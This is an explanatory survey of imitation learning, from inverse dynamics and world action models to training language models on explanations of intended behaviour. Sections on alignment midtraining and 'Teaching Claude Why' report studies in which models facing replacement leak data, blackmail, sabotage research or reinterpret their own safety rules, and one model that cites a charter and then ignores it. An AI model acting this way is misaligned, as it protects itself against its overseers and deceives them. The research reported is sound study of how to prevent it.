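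Suppose a player in a video game repeatedly passes a box, going left 80% of the time and right 20%. If we code left as +1 and right as −1, the average action is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. The cloner's best single prediction is 0.6, a weak left turn that may hit the box, and its average squared error is 0.64. The player's position a moment later shows which side the player chose, so a model that sees this position can predict the action exactly, reducing the error from 0.64 to 0. If the player always went left, the variance would already be 0, and seeing the later position would not reduce the error.

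### What a wrong prediction costs

A robot playing the game has only a predicted future. Schäfer and colleagues account for this in a corollary, where the cloner's error minus the two-model policy's error becomes

$$\Delta+\delta+\beta.$$

δ is the cloner's estimation variance minus the inverse dynamics model's, and β is the same difference for squared bias. Wrong next-state predictions add bias to the inverse dynamics model, which makes β negative. If the variances are equal, the two-model policy predicts actions better only when its extra squared bias is smaller than Δ.

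That is hard to do at the box. A predictor that always expects the player to go left makes the robot steer +1, which is wrong by 2 on one pass in five. Its average squared error is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, worse than the cloner's 0.64. A predictor that picks sides at random in the player's own proportions disagrees with the player on 32% of passes, for an error of 1.28. Half of that is squared bias and half is variance. The January version of the paper treats prediction as a source of bias only, but the abstract of the later conference version, *When Does Predictive Inverse Dynamics Outperform Behavior Cloning?*, also lists variance as a drawback.

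With unlimited data, no predictor that sees only the current state could have a lower squared error than the cloner here, because 0.6 already minimises that error. But both robots with higher errors get past the box cleanly, and the cloner may not. Squared error is a poor measure of performance when the robot can pass on either side. A cloner that outputs probabilities would also get past the box, as it would at the courier's fork, so part of the advantage is only over cloners that don't output probabilities.

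Schäfer and colleagues also turn the theorem into a ratio of sample sizes. For large samples and estimators without bias, the cloner needs at least

$$1+\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(a\mid s)]}$$

times as many samples to reach an error of ε. For a target of 0.72 at the box, the ratio is 1 + 0.64/0.08 = 9. It grows without limit as the target approaches 0.64, since the cloner can't get below that figure with any amount of data. But the assumption of no bias does most of the work, and at the box it would require the predictor to know which side the player was about to choose.

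### Four navigation tasks and a video game

The experiments measure how well the learner performs the task, so they avoid the problem with squared error. In the first set, an agent moves around a two-dimensional map and must reach four to ten goals in a fixed order. The environment adds random noise to every movement. A person recorded 50 demonstrations of each of four tasks with a gamepad, and Schäfer and colleagues trained both methods on 1 to 50 of them, with 20 random seeds.

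The state predictor was a lookup that found the recorded state nearest to the agent's current one, among those with the same next goal, and returned the state one step later in that recording. The table gives the number of demonstrations the cloner needed divided by the number the two-model policy needed to reach each of three performance levels, measured relative to the best performance achieved on the task.

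| Level | Four room | Zigzag | Maze | Multiroom | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.25 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 95% | 4.0 | 1.33 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The cloner needed about three times as many demonstrations as the two-model policy on average, and up to five times as many. These ratios are coarse because the experiment used only eight dataset sizes. With enough demonstrations, the cloner did about as well. Its best scores were between 95% and 99% of goals reached, compared with 98% or 99% for the two-model policy.

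The theorem correctly predicted where the future state would affect the choice of action. The player's actions varied most around the goals, where the trained inverse dynamics model changed its action according to the future state it received. Elsewhere the future state had little effect, and the model acted much like a behaviour cloning model.

The second test used *Bleeding Edge*, a commercial 3D game. The agents played from video at 30 frames per second, on a remote server with unpredictable delays. The task was a tour of about 36 seconds with 11 milestones, such as steering round a box, climbing a ramp and hitting a gong. Two people who knew the task scored the attempts without knowing which method had produced them. The two-model policy reached 87% of milestones after training on 15 demonstrations. The cloner reached 81% with 25 demonstrations and, according to Microsoft, about 60% with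 15.

From these figures, Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the cloner needed 66% more demonstrations. But they tested only 5, 15, 20, 25 and 30 demonstrations, so the two-model policy could have passed 80% at any point between 5 and 15, and the cloner between 20 and 25. The cloner could therefore have needed between 1.3 and 5 times as many demonstrations. In a harder task that they used for tuning, with 30 demonstrations, the cloner scored 88% and the two-model policy 86%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

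### How much purpose the predictors contained

In the 3D game, the predictor used a single demonstration, chosen at random before the test. At each time step, its target was the next state in that recording, about a thirtieth of a second later, regardless of what had happened in the current game. It is hard to call this a model of what the player was trying to achieve.

It still did more than replay the player's actions. When the researchers replayed recorded actions at their original times, network delays soon put the actions out of sync with the game, and the run failed. The inverse dynamics model could correct for this because it compared the recorded state with what was on the screen.

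But the recording also gave the policy information that the cloner lacked. The time step indicates roughly how far through the tour the agent should be, which matters when two places look alike. Microsoft describes another task in the game where the right move depends on whether the agent is visiting a place for the first or second time, which a single view doesn't show. Giving the cloner the time step too would help to show how much of the gain came from knowing the time.

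A cloner could also use the lookup from the navigation tasks, by finding the nearest recorded state and copying the action the player took there. Schäfer and colleagues compared their method only with a neural-network cloner, so some of the method's advantage on small datasets may come from the lookup.

They also replaced the human player with a planning program that always takes the same action in the same state. This leaves almost no action variance for the future to explain, so Δ is close to zero and the theorem predicts little or no gain. But in Multiroom, the one task where they compared the methods on the planner's data, the two-model policy still kept its advantage. The cloner became less stable and did worse than it had with human demonstrations. The researchers suggest that the planner's routes were so narrow that the cloner had too little data about the states it reached when it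 drifted off them. The narrow routes also made the lookup more accurate. Both effects are plausible, but they come from the narrow routes, not from removing action variance.

### The same policy in the end

A second explanation covers the planner better. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, studied learners that have a few demonstrations and a much larger set of recordings without actions. Such a learner can train a video model on the recordings to predict the next state and act through an inverse dynamics model, as before. Or it can use the inverse dynamics model to guess the missing actions and train an ordinary cloner on the guesses, which is known as labelling. Baker and colleagues did this in Minecraft in 2022, using paid players' recordings to label gameplay videos from the internet.

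Morin and colleagues proved that both routes lead to the same policy when the supply of action-free recordings is unlimited and the networks are flexible enough. If demonstrations are unlimited too, that policy is the expert's own:

$$\int p^*(s'\mid s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s,s')\,ds'=\pi^*(a\mid s).$$

The asterisks mark the true distributions. With enough data, cloning recovers the same policy, so predicting the next state first can help only when data are scarce and the inverse dynamics can be estimated more accurately than the policy. They also showed that, if the next-state model is exact, the final policy's average divergence from the expert is no greater than the inverse dynamics model's error.

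They give two reasons why the inverse dynamics should take fewer demonstrations to learn. One is that it is often simpler than the expert's policy. In a maze, an agent whose position changed by one square to the right must have moved right. This rule holds in every corridor, and a linear classifier can represent it. The policy depends on the whole layout, so a learner more or less has to memorise it.

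Morin and colleagues tested this in mazes of up to 50 by 50 squares with a deterministic expert, so Δ was zero. A linear inverse dynamics model reached perfect accuracy with enough examples, but a linear cloner never did. A five-layer cloner could represent the route, but it needed more data than the linear inverse dynamics model, and the gap widened as the mazes grew. When the goal moved between trips, the cloner needed the goal's location, but the inverse dynamics model worked without it.

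How simple the inverse dynamics model is depends on the environment's dynamics. In another version of the maze, the agent sometimes stayed in place regardless of its action. When that happens, the action can't be inferred from the two identical positions, so the model has to learn the expert's policy. Its advantage disappeared entirely only when the agent never moved.

The other reason is that inverse dynamics is often less random than the expert, which is close to Schäfer and colleagues' point about variance. On an open grid, an expert going from the top left corner to the bottom right can move right or down at almost every step and still take a shortest path. Each pair of successive positions determines the move, however randomly the expert chose it. As Morin and colleagues made the expert more random, the cloner's success fell with small datasets, but labelling was much less affected.

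In the maze tests, the inverse dynamics model received the true next state, as if from a perfect video model. This left out the hard part of the task, deciding where to go next. The learner in this setting needs fewer action labels, but it also needs many recordings that somebody still has to find or make. Schäfer and colleagues' learner had to get both models from the same few demonstrations, so it saves data more directly, but its predictor had much less to learn from.

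### Results with action-free recordings

Recordings without actions are often much easier to obtain, because nobody has to log a player's button presses or a robot's motor commands. Morin and colleagues tested the value of such recordings on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. They used 2.6 million recorded steps without actions and varied the number of steps with actions. Labelling beat cloning by a wide margin in nine games and helped a little or not at all in the other seven.

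The differences between games roughly match the two reasons. The average gain was larger in games where the character moves only in response to the player than in games with momentum, gravity or moving platforms, where the same change of position can have several causes. The gain also tended to be larger where knowing the future removed more of the uncertainty about the action, although this relationship was loose.

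In Push-T, a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Morin and colleagues trained the learner on ten demonstrations with action labels and on the remaining recordings without them. They did the same for ten long tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, with two labelled demonstrations of each task. In both cases, about 5% of the recordings had action labels. The methods based on inverse dynamics beat cloning in most comparisons, and by an especially large margin on Push-T. An action in Push-T is the position the pusher should move to, so a model can almost read the action from the next image.

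These comparisons were fairly demanding, since the cloner's network had also trained on all the action-free video before learning to act. But they covered only three seeds, and the action-free recordings came from the same expert doing the same tasks. Internet videos would usually show different people, equipment and goals.

Labelling also helps test whether these methods model a task's purpose. Its final policy is trained by plain behaviour cloning and predicts no future state when it acts. On Push-T and LIBERO, this policy did only slightly worse than the version that predicts future states, so most of the benefit seems to come from better use of the recordings.

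### When the goal is hidden

A learner may also use inverse dynamics only to train its image encoder, which turns a camera image into a short list of numbers. In *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023) trained encoders this way on demonstrations of many tasks, without telling the learner which task each demonstration showed. They then froze each encoder and used behaviour cloning to train a small policy on its output, usually from two to ten demonstrations of a single task.

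Across six sets of simulated tasks, an encoder trained by inverse dynamics, which predicts the action from the images before and after it, was the only one that consistently beat learning from scratch. It did much better than an encoder trained by cloning in the three sets where the first image gave no clue to the expert's goal, such as moving an object to an unmarked position. In the other three, such as opening or locking a door, the scene's starting arrangement revealed the task, and the gap largely disappeared.

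Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an extreme case to show why. Each observation is a direction, and the expert's action is that direction rotated by a hidden angle that differs randomly between demonstrations. Averaged over all the angles, every action is equally likely after every observation, so even with unlimited data the best cloner learns nothing from the observation. Its encoder could map every observation to the same numbers without making its predictions worse. An inverse dynamics model can still learn a useful encoder, because the outcome of each action reveals what the action was, whatever the angle.

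Inverse dynamics thus did better in these tests largely because it made up for a missing goal label. It helps less when the designers can record the goal or the scene already shows it. At a fork like the courier's, a state predictor would still need the goal as an input.

### Predicting while acting in new conditions

Separating the two models should help when the van changes but not when the roads do. If the courier's company buys a van with different steering, the predicted route is still right, and a few test drives by anyone could provide the data to retrain the inverse dynamics model. If the council closes the flat road, the predictor will still predict that the van takes it.

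World action models, a recent kind of robot system, allow a broader test. They start from a network trained to generate video and learn to predict both future images and the robot's actions. Generating the images is slow, so researchers disagree about whether the robot needs to do it while acting. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept video prediction in training but skipped it when the robot acted. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, this version succeeded on 91.8% of trials, compared with 91.3% for a version that predicted the future before acting. Without video prediction in training, success fell to 83.8%. However, Gao and colleagues note that the version that predicted first had the highest success rate of the variants on a real towel-folding task. The version that skipped prediction finished that task faster.

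In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison under conditions that the demonstrations didn't cover. Their two policies had the same network, data and training budget. In one, the part that chooses actions could use the network's internal representation of the future, while in the other it could use only the present. The figures are success rates on LIBERO.

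| Test | With the future | Present only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary conditions | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, with action-free video of them | 69.9% | 5.9% |

In ordinary conditions the two policies performed almost equally well, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues. Predicting the future helped when demonstrations were few or conditions changed, and it helped most when the robot had seen a task on video but had no recorded actions for it. We would expect this if the network learns from the video where a task leads and the inverse dynamics carries over from other tasks. Neither policy could do much on a new task without any data, so the robot wasn't working out unfamiliar purposes for itself.

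The robot can work from an unfinished picture of the future. The network normally turns random noise into images over ten passes. When Zhou and colleagues stopped it after the first pass, they kept nearly all the benefit on the tasks they checked, and the other nine passes added at most 1.8 percentage points. A version trained to stop after one pass ran 3.8 times as fast as full prediction and reached 79.5% under changed conditions. On a real two-armed robot, video of a new sorting task, without recorded actions, raised success on that task from 2.2% to 87.8%.

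Two methods from November 2026 also avoid generating video of the future. *iWAM* (2026) chooses actions using features from a single pass through the video network. *Future Representation Distillation for Imagination-free World Action Models* (2026) trains the robot's image encoder to reproduce what a video model would predict. It reports a higher success rate on real robots than a system that generates video, while running almost 18 times as fast.

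Large amounts of robot data can partly replace prediction. π<sub>0.5</sub> is a vision-language-action policy that predicts no future images but had already trained on many other robot recordings. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 84.4% of trials under changed conditions, more than any of the world action models. On the new tasks, it succeeded on only 9.4%. The predictive policy reached 69.9% on those tasks by learning from action-free videos, which π<sub>0.5</sub> could not learn from.

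## Training on the reasons behind a demonstration

Thirty recorded mornings did not settle the choice between the hill and the nine-kilometre canal path. If the courier had written one sentence in the van's log, "I'd drive ten extra kilometres to avoid that hill", the company would know the answer without recording another trip.

A learner can train directly on explanations of a demonstration's purpose instead of inferring the purpose from behaviour. It still has to connect the words to the right actions, and the explanations have to be true.

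### Thought Cloning

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, ran an early test with simulated agents. Every step of their demonstrations includes a sentence about what the demonstrator is thinking, alongside the observation and the action. One network learns to write the next thought, and another learns to choose an action given that thought. Together they minimise

$$-\sum_{t}\Big[\alpha\log\pi(h_t\mid m,\,o_{\le t},\,h_{<t})+\log\pi(a_t\mid m,\,o_{\le t},\,h_t)\Big],$$

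where *m* is the agent's mission, *o* stands for its observations and *h* for its thoughts. Both terms are the log loss from behavioural cloning, applied to words and then to actions. The constant α sets how much the words count, and Hu and Clune set it to 2. The arrangement resembles predictive inverse dynamics, with a sentence in place of the predicted state.

The agents carried out missions at the hardest level of BabyAI, a grid world with nine rooms and some locked doors. An agent sees only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it. A mission, such as opening a door and then putting a ball next to a box, can take hundreds of steps. A hand-coded solver produced a million demonstrations, and Hu and Clune translated its internal plan at each step into a written thought such as "open red door to explore". They added some random thoughts and actions to make the data more like human commentary.

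The agent trained on thoughts learned much faster than an ordinary cloner and finished with a higher success rate. It also beat a nearly identical network trained only on actions, so its extra parameters don't explain the difference. On missions longer or more complicated than most in training, its lead over the cloner grew as the missions became less familiar. When given the solver's thoughts in place of its own, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions, which suggests that most of its failures came from deciding what to do next rather than from carrying it out.

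These explanations were unusually good because they came from the program that chose the actions. Apart from the added noise, they were accurate and named the current subgoal, so much of the benefit may have come from effectively having a goal label at every step. A person talking while playing a game would leave things out, change the subject and sometimes give a reason that wasn't the real one. Hu and Clune hoped that others would train agents on narrated internet videos, but they didn't test this.

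Cloned thoughts can fail in the same way as cloned actions. An early version of Hu and Clune's agent, trained only on the solver's correct thoughts, went back and forth between wrong plans in testing because it had never practised recovering from one. When they abruptly switched it to its own thoughts during training, it produced too much nonsense. Gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own solved the problem.

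The researchers could diagnose this because they could read the agent's thoughts. They also stopped the agent when its thoughts showed that it planned to do something forbidden, such as touching a red object, which prevented almost all violations in three tests. The method works only if an agent's thoughts match what it does next, as they nearly always did in BabyAI.

### Two reasons to like cream cheese

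The thoughts in BabyAI describe what an agent is doing. Two studies from May 2026 tested whether a language model generalises better if it also learns why its behaviour is right.

Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on demonstrations, which are conversations where an assistant responds as they want it to. This training is behavioural cloning. Some developers also write a document that sets out the intended behaviour, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage before fine-tuning on demonstrations, in which the model trains by next-token prediction on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it.

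In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant gave opinions about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they value things associated with America. The researchers took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model not yet trained to act as an assistant. They trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by American values, then trained both on the same cheese conversations.

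The two copies then gave different answers on subjects that the conversations never covered. The copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and on general conversations, but not on the cheese opinions, showed these values less strongly. Like the courier's note, the documents therefore seem to have favoured one of several purposes that fitted the demonstrations equally well.

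But a model could also pick up American values from the documents without using them to interpret any demonstration. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models to separate these effects. Let *T* be a model's score for one of the values, *D* the documents and *C* the cheese conversations. They calculated

$$\big[T(D,C)-T(\text{no }D,C)\big]-\big[T(D,\text{no }C)-T(\text{no }D,\text{no }C)\big].$$

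This is how much the documents add when the model also trains on the cheese conversations, minus how much they add when it doesn't. A positive result means the documents and demonstrations together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The asterisks mark results whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, though for Gemma and America the interval barely excludes it.

| Model | Affordability | America |
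|---|---:|---:|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160* |
| Gemma | 0.115* | 0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.199* | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084* | 0.062* |

Only Gemma and Granite showed the effect for both values. OLMo, Qwen and Mistral-Nemo gave more pro-American answers after training on the documents alone than after training on the documents and the cheese conversations. These results suggest that an explanation has a small and unreliable effect on how models of this size generalise from demonstrations. They don't refute the original experiment, because Baines and colleagues didn't have all the original data and scoring code and trained each version only once.

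### What the saving in demonstrations leaves out

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. They wrote a spec for these tests about how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a good end may not justify harmful means, and it also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were conversations with a single reply and involved no email or other tools.

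Baines and colleagues later re-measured the trained models that the original team had released. The figures below are the rates of misaligned actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No additional training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

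The documents greatly reduced misconduct in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, demonstrations with reasoning had already removed most of the misconduct, and the documents reduced it by only three more percentage points in the second measurement.

The demonstrations in the middle row already include written reasoning, so the experiment tests where to put the reasons rather than whether to include them. On both models, training on the documents and then on demonstrations without reasoning worked better than training only on demonstrations with reasoning, so an explanation can evidently help even when it isn't in the demonstration.

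Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. A Qwen2.5 model that had trained on the documents needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to do as well as one that hadn't. For Qwen3, the fraction was about a sixtieth without reasoning and a tenth with it. These estimates come from one training run per condition.

This saving doesn't count the 41 million tokens of documents, which stayed the same regardless of the number of demonstrations. If a demonstration is about 500 tokens long, the documents contain as much text as 82,000 demonstrations, slightly more than the largest set in the experiment, so the total training text may not have fallen. Replacing demonstrations with documents makes sense when documents are easier to produce, for example when each demonstration takes an expert's time. It matters less when a language model can write both.

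With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. By then, both versions took almost no misaligned actions, so a harder test might still show a difference.

The order of training may matter too. In an online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, a reader argued that a model should learn the spec before it has any concept of itself. Otherwise, it might infer that its trainers want certain traits and display them for that reason. One of the researchers replied that the method is normally applied before a model learns to act as an assistant, as in the cheese experiment. The email tests used models that had already learned to do so, the researcher explained, because the team wanted to know whether the method could improve models like those already in use.

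### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, put the reasons into the responses themselves. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model that misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, collected the model's responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it didn't take the harmful option. Training on these responses reduced misconduct only to 15%, even though every example showed the right choice in a situation very like the tests.

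They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an added instruction, such as one to think carefully about the role of AI agents and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only the responses that avoided the harmful option. These responses more often discussed the ethics of the choice instead of just avoiding the harmful option. Training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

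In their most efficient dataset, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice. For example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should set it, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

| Training data | Approximate tokens | Misconduct |
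|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, harmful choices filtered out | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice dataset worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger, even though the assistant never faced a dilemma of its own in the advice data. This reduction in data is easier to interpret than the one from midtraining, because there are no explanatory documents to add to the total.

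A low misconduct score on dilemmas like those in training could mean only that the model had learned to recognise the test, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment covering a wider range of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misconduct in this assessment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score of the versions compared. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

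The same team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its thinking. Training on a large collection of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

### Reasons, better responses or more rules

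Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn why a behaviour makes sense. But the instructions that produced more ethical reasoning may also have improved the responses in other ways. Reasoning through a dilemma is likely to lead to a better response, such as raising an objection with the right person.

Their test of how they made the advice dataset suggests that the drop in misconduct came at least partly from the quality of the responses. Claude drafted each user's question, revised it, and wrote a response while instructed to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to follow that part more closely. Skipping the question revision raised misconduct from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, barely better than no training.

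The first drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas, and presumably most of them gave some reasons, so including reasons wasn't enough. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, the recommendations and the tone, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. A cleaner test would keep the recommendations the same and either delete the reasons or replace them with equally long text about something else.

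Li and colleagues came closer to such a test by comparing three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, a second added an explanation of the values behind each rule, and a third added many detailed subrules. The two longer specs were equal in length, and the amount of training text was the same for all three. Both longer specs led to fewer misaligned actions than the rules alone, so explaining a rule isn't the only way to make it generalise.

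The explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules in preventing what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

This is the best evidence in either study that reasons have an effect that extra detail doesn't. Learning what a rule is for plausibly makes a model less likely to distort it. But the result concerns one kind of bad reasoning in one family of models, and on Qwen3 there was little misuse left for either addition to remove.

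Models can also generalise broadly without training on any explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. They used reinforcement learning to reward a model for meeting each scenario's criteria for a good response. These scenarios made up only 5% of the training data, yet the model beat an equally trained baseline on 44 of 53 separate tests. Another model, trained on the same scenarios but rewarded for general helpfulness, did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests in that comparison.

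The gain therefore came from the reward rather than from the scenarios alone. Like an inferred reward, it encoded what the trainers wanted, but they wrote it themselves. In a further experiment, the scenarios with these criteria were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Unlike fine-tuning on explained demonstrations, this method needs many attempts by the model and a reliable way to grade them.

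### Results from other developers

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the May studies, and adapts both methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a list of good traits, then trained the model on documents that described Gemini as having them and on conversations that demonstrated them. The conversations improved results on all four alignment tests, which included emails, other tools and long arguments with a hostile user. The documents helped on most tests and often added to the effect of the conversations.

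The team worked on the documents for many weeks without a positive result. Some early models became much less capable, and others could list the desired traits when asked about good values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team suspects that critiquing and rewriting the examples is the most important step, but didn't test each step separately. The suspicion fits Kutasov and colleagues' result.

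Google DeepMind also found that too many sensible examples of one kind can teach a model a bad habit. In one early dataset, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was vague. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". A written reason for asking would have to be specific enough for the model to learn when not to ask.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) had earlier reached a more discouraging result. It followed up *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had reported that training on positive descriptions of AI made models better behaved, and that the improvement lasted through later training. OpenAI used a model about the size of its o4-mini. One version trained on 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AI systems that chose well, which also explained why the systems avoided the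 alternative. Another trained on documents about AI systems that chose badly. Both then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the two versions differed as expected. On more realistic conversations they mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a version trained on neither set of documents. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, whichever choice they described.

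These results conflict less with the May studies than they seem to. Li and colleagues found that documents worked best when combined with demonstrations, but OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so its models never trained on demonstrations of the behaviour in the documents. The later reinforcement learning also differed. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, and their models kept their improvement throughout, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems.

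### Demonstrations that contradict the explanation

Baines and colleagues tested whether the documents still help when some demonstrations are bad, starting with the email problem. When 2% of the demonstrations were bad, Qwen2.5's rate of misaligned actions with the documents rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without them. At 20% bad demonstrations, the rate with the documents was 67%, the same as with no additional training. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only at 80%. At every proportion tested, models trained on the documents took misaligned actions less often than models trained only on the demonstrations.

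Li and colleagues had reported more robustness than this. However, in the data behind that claim, the rate of misaligned actions was already about 50% before they added any bad demonstrations, compared with 5% in their main result for the same training. Starting so high left the rate little room to rise.

The team then invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter for sharing work fairly, and another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The team trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the fair choice was also the cheapest.

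When the two motives later led to different choices of crew, the model with the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

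This failure is less remarkable than it sounds, even though 164 examples outweighed 190 million tokens. The other 8,028 demonstrations fit both motives equally well, so they are no evidence for either, and every demonstration that could distinguish between the motives contradicted the documents. A careful learner would also have to take that seriously, especially since choosing the cheapest crew explained all 8,192 demonstrations and following the charter explained only 98%. This is a practical problem because large training sets are likely to contain some contradictory examples by accident, and developers may not know which ones they are.

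The change didn't show up in conversation. The charter models trained with and without the 164 examples knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to claim that they preferred following rules to making a profit.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules missing from the demonstrations. The documents included all seven of the charter's decision rules, but the demonstrations covered only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% on the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions. Part of the gain therefore came from the worked examples, which are demonstrations in another format. In a separate test with an invented programming language, the model used the undemonstrated rules less as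 it trained on demonstrations of the others.

They note that they copied public methods and that AI companies may have better ones. They ran most conditions only once. The form of the later training also mattered. When they replaced the ambiguous demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the same assignments, using a Gemma 4 model without written reasoning, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 after ordinary fine-tuning. When they let the model reason before answering, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

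## When the learner infers the wrong purpose

The maximum-entropy learner inferred rewards for the courier's two roads based on an assumption about how the courier chooses. A courier who took the flat road out of habit, or who misjudged how steep the hill was, could produce the same recordings. If the assumption is wrong, the learner can fit the recordings perfectly and still infer a purpose that the courier doesn't have.

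### Three accounts of one courier

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer about a person's reward without assuming anything about how rational the person is. They described a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). They assumed that the learner knows this policy perfectly, to rule out a shortage of data as the problem.

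At least three accounts then fit the courier, or anyone else:

| Account | Reward | Planner | A robot that maximised this reward would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever the courier does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the courier |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever the courier does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Avoid everything the courier does |
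| Habit only | 0 for everything | Produces the courier's actions, whatever the reward | Have no reason to do one thing rather than another |

All three accounts predict the same turn at every junction. The rational account again rewrites the cloned policy as a reward. More sensible accounts also have opposites that predict the same behaviour. For example, a courier who dislikes hills and plans well behaves exactly like one who loves hills and always picks the worst plan for reaching them.

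Recordings from a second town were enough to determine the courier's penalties when the learner knew the choice rule. They aren't enough when the planner is unknown, because some planner could turn any reward into any behaviour in that town too.

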